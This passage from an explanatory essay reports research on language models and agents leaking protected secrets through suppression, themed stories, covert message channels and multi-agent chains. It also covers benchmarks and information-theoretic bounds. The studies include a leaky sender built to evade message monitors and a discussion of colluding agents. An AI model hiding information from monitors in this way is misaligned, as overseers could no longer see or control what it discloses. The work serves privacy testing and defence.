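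The decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, they recovered the exact number in 82% of cases from Opus and 44% from Gemini, while a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000. Few or none of these four-digit numbers had appeared in the decoders' training data, so the decoders had learned a pattern rather than memorized a list of numbers. With eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked short secrets, but the decoders did no better than chance on either model when secrets had four or more digits.

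These are the best results for each model across many kinds of request and several decoders. Opus's 82% also depended on an adversary who adapted her requests to earlier replies; with fixed requests, the figure was 44%. Adapting the requests made the results worse for Gemini.

### What a successful guess refutes

If an observer can reliably guess the secret better than chance, the probabilities of some replies must depend on the secret. All eight models leaked one-digit secrets, so they all violate noninterference.

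A model satisfies opacity whenever it samples from its full list of tokens, so the results don't show a violation. But an observer who is right 82% of the time about a four-digit number has learned nearly everything she wanted to know. A limit on how probable the secret may become to an observer would rule this out.

A failed guess proves much less, because a different observer might succeed. Fairoze and colleagues ran another test with real user requests and a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. A decoder still identified Opus's secret 61% of the time from what was left, such as length and style. The best result for GPT-5.4 nano was 26%, well above the 10% expected by chance. Decoders trained on shuffled secrets did no better than chance, so the signal wasn't an accident of the method. A developer who had tested GPT-5.4 nano only with longer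 numbers might have concluded that its replies didn't depend on the secret.

### How protecting a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the value that it has to protect. For an N-digit secret they measure it as

> suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the secret turns up among the N-digit numbers that the model writes. A two-digit secret should turn up 1% of the time by chance. Opus's suppression was 0.63, which means that the secret turned up about 0.37% of the time. An observer who knows about this habit can treat each number that appears as a little less likely to be the secret. A database censor that refuses only dangerous answers gives itself away in the same manner.

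Two findings support this explanation. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoders could recover only the protected one. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. However, that correlation comes mainly from the gap between leaky and resistant models. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Opus but leaked less.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. The table shows how often a decoder got a digit of a two-digit secret right, where chance is 10%.

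| Model | Brief request for privacy | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5% | 5% | 6% |

For Opus and GPT-5.4, a more forceful instruction made the secret easier to recover. The low figures in the first column are weaker evidence because the team trained each decoder only on replies to the standard instruction. A decoder trained on replies to the brief request might have done better.

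When the secret is a short number, a possible remedy for suppression is to train the model until it outputs the secret exactly as often as any other number. Fairoze and colleagues don't know how to extend this to secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the sentences whose probability would have to stay the same.

### What the observer has to know

The adversary in these tests knows which model she is dealing with and can query the public version beforehand, using secrets she made up. This is the familiar assumption that the observer knows the agent's policy, except that she learns it from samples. She doesn't need the exact wording of the instruction. For the 82% result, the queries would cost about $5,000, but she could then use the same decoder against every user of that model.

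She does need to know the secret's length, and the prompt has to single out a particular value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific number to avoid. Ordinary clutter also helps hide the secret. When the secret was one line in a memory file and the context held other numbers, a decoder recovered two-digit secrets from Opus only 3% of the time, compared with 38% when the prompt announced the secret and held little else. It still recovered 60% of them from Gemini. With other numbers present, exact recovery of four-digit secrets stayed below 3% for both models in every arrangement, which is far above chance but far below 82%.

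### Stories that lean toward the secret or away from it

Most secrets aren't numbers and are harder to score. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word and asked each for a short story. The same model then read two stories and tried to pick the one whose writer had been hiding a given word. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

| Writer | Told not to reveal or hint at the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
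|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but its theme often did. Sonnet, hiding "violin", described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder version, the reader had 20 attempts to name the word without seeing any options. Opus named 14 of 30.

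The stronger instruction in the last column reversed the result for most models. When hiding "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. A reader looking for patience picks the other story, so the score falls below 50%. But a score of 9% is as informative as one of 91%, because an observer who knows about the reversal can choose the opposite story. Unless she knows which instruction the model received, she can't tell whether the story leans toward the secret or away from it. Telling the reader to look for signs of avoidance lifted the score above 50% for only two of the six models tested this way.

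Sonnet's usual choice of setting caused another leak. Under the stronger instruction, it set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse when the secret was something else, but wrote about a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse". As with policy B's missing offer, someone who knows what the model usually does can learn the secret from what it leaves out.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to the prompt and write more varied stories, which gives the secret more choices to influence. Fairoze and colleagues found that leakage also increased with training in the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think. Its replies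 left an observer with 2.9 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret before the later stages of training and 1.4 bits afterward.

Each model wrote only 15 stories per condition, and the 420 comparisons behind each score reuse them. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

Short jokes seemed to leak nothing, with scores between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four, it told a joke about a library, which it also told when it had no secret. The reader couldn't use the difference, since neither joke is related to any of the secret words. But if the same secrets always produce the library joke, an observer who has learned the pattern can narrow 15 candidates to four. One joke per secret isn't enough to tell whether this was a pattern or chance, so the test doesn't establish noninterference even for jokes.

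Distracting the model helped in some cases. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to concentrate on a decoy word, the score for the real secret fell to 51%, and the decoy leaked instead. The method didn't work for Sonnet.

### Messages that look normal

A developer can run these tests because she chooses the secret and knows which replies it produced. A monitor of a deployed agent usually sees only the messages. Suppose one assistant answers "taken" instead of "busy" for one in six occupied slots, chosen at random, and another answers "taken" exactly when the slot is medical. With the earlier probabilities, both assistants send "free" 40% of the time, "busy" 50% and "taken" 10%. A monitor that counts messages can't distinguish them, although the second assistant reveals every medical appointment.

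*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. In its setting, an agent reads an incident report and tells another agent which of 16 teams should handle it. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the second agent doesn't need. Two senders can produce identical statistics, even for a monitor that knows the correct team for every incident, while one reveals nothing about the private fact and the other reveals it completely.

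They also built a deliberately leaky sender from a small open model. A decoder recovered the private fact from all 8,192 test messages. The sender chose the right team 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. Monitors that looked for unusual wording or structure did little better than chance.

Restricting the messages works better than watching them. In this case, a program can read the team's name from each message, discard the rest and send the name in a fixed format. The receiving agent makes the same decisions as before. If the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for each team, Pandey and colleagues prove that

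> information about the private fact, in bits ≤ 2 × the rate of wrong team choices

which came to 0.028 bits in their test. The bound holds even if the two agents are colluding and share a secret key.

### Does the disclosure fit its setting?

Most privacy benchmarks test for plain disclosure. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which somebody first shared the information. For example, a medical fact may go to a doctor but not to a hiring manager. Such a norm works like a knowledge constraint with a named observer, but norms are often unwritten, so benchmark designers have to state them explicitly.

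Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, which has 936 office tasks across 11 applications such as email and calendars. In one, an agent has to update a hiring manager about a candidate and comes across a background check that the manager shouldn't see. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, leaked something in 32.5% of tasks, the lowest rate among 12 agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. All of them completed at least 93% of the tasks. The average leakage rate was 17% for credit card details and 85% for personal preferences.

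These rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary work. The team reworded the tasks to make leaks more likely and kept only those on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. The benchmark is better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how often they leak.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that a whole team shares. One of its examples is essentially the scheduling constraint. Each fact in its 265 scenarios is labeled for whether the task needs it and for who may know it. Human reviewers agreed with 87% of the labels about need and 81% of the labels about who may know, so even people don't fully agree on the norms.

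They compared three arrangements, each with a strong instruction to protect privacy. The table shows the share of inappropriate facts the agents passed on, then the share of needed facts they gathered.

| Arrangement | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole team | 40%, 99% | 19%, 91% |
| One agent per person, with a coordinator | 18%, 83% | 16%, 78% |
| One agent per person, without a coordinator | 11%, 68% | 12%, 69% |

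Dividing the data among agents reduced leaks, but partly because the agents shared less of everything. Even in the best configuration, about 80% of runs leaked something or missed a fact that the task needed. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as the single agent, passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task but 36% of private details attached to a needed fact, such as the reason for an absence. Most failures therefore come from not separating what the recipient needs from the private details attached to it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a related trade-off in somewhat older models, in which models that conveyed more of the essential information also tended to commit more violations.

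### What a judge of the text can't see

In these benchmarks, another language model judges whether a protected fact appears in what the agent wrote. This judge can catch a background check pasted into an email. Neither it nor a filter on outgoing messages can catch policy B, because the reply that makes "busy" revealing isn't in the text.

Fairoze and colleagues had Opus write emails and other routine texts for a fictional user, each time with 15 facts from the user's profile in its context. An adversary then had to decide from the text whether a particular fact was in the context. A judge that looked for the facts in the text detected 8% of those in the context and wrongly reported 2% of those absent from it. A classifier trained on Opus's writing detected 64% but wrongly reported 32%. When it was set to match the judge's 2% rate of false reports, the classifier detected 14%.

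In one email about productivity at work, the classifier detected that Opus had seen a note about two books on adoption, though the email never mentioned them. A benchmark that looks for leaks by reading the text would have found none. The comparison used only one profile, and detecting that a fact was in the context is easier than working out an unknown fact. Still, the result shows that a perfect score on such a benchmark would leave noninterference untested.

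A judge can also miss violations by checking only the final output. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, in which this approach missed the 41.7% of violations that occurred elsewhere, such as in messages between agents and shared memory.

### Leaks that build up

The more agents handle a secret, the more chances there are for one of them to repeat it. *PRISM* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of K agents. If the secret enters at step i and pⱼ is the probability that agent j repeats it, the probability that at least one later agent does so is

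> P = 1 − (1 − pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₊₂) … (1 − p_K)

With ten later agents and a probability of 5% each, the result is 40%.

Putting average rates into such a formula can greatly exaggerate the build-up. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks on the first run. If every task had the same chance of a leak on each run, the model would have leaked at least once in 86% of tasks over five runs. It actually did so in 46%, because the leaks were concentrated in the same tasks. Guo and colleagues also found that the number of steps an agent took had only a weak effect on leakage.

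Conversations leak more as they get longer. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families discuss everyday matters, such as a negotiation with a landlord. Leakage rose by up to three times when the conversation went from one turn to six. Leakage grew less than the number of turns did, so later turns probably revealed fewer new facts than the first.

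Adding agents also changes who receives a secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios with different numbers and arrangements of agents. The overall disclosure rate stayed between 61% and 63%, but disclosure to added agents rose from zero in the smallest arrangement, which had none, to as much as 52% in larger ones. A developer who tracks only how often a secret appears would miss this change, whereas a knowledge constraint specifies the observer.

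Shared memory can move leaks instead of preventing them. When Gupta and colleagues gave the separate agents both private and shared memory, the agents sent fewer messages containing inappropriate facts. But facts that some users shouldn't see ended up in memory that those users' agents could read. The rate at which facts reached the wrong user rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction.

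Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, prove a limit on the total leakage from a chain of N agents. Agent i holds a secret Sᵢ, and its message Oᵢ to the next agent may contain at most εᵢ bits of information about that secret. Then

> I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

For five agents with a limit of 0.01 bits each, the total is at most 0.31 bits. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that information about them reaches later agents only through the messages.

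This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that leakage doubles with each agent. If the agents' other inputs are also independent of the secrets and of one another, a smaller bound follows. The last message contains at most ε_N bits about the last agent's own secret. Any further information it contains about earlier secrets can't exceed what the previous message contained about them, since processing a message can't create information about the secrets behind it. Repeating this argument for each earlier agent gives a bound of ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 0.05 bits for the five agents.

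Neither bound covers agents whose inputs are related. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe work by Patil and colleagues in which an adversary combined harmless answers from several agents to work out facts that no agent had stated. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), information-flow control is the only type of protection that covers both this kind of leak and inferences drawn across a session. But checking labels one message at a time misses combinations such as the website list and the hash function.
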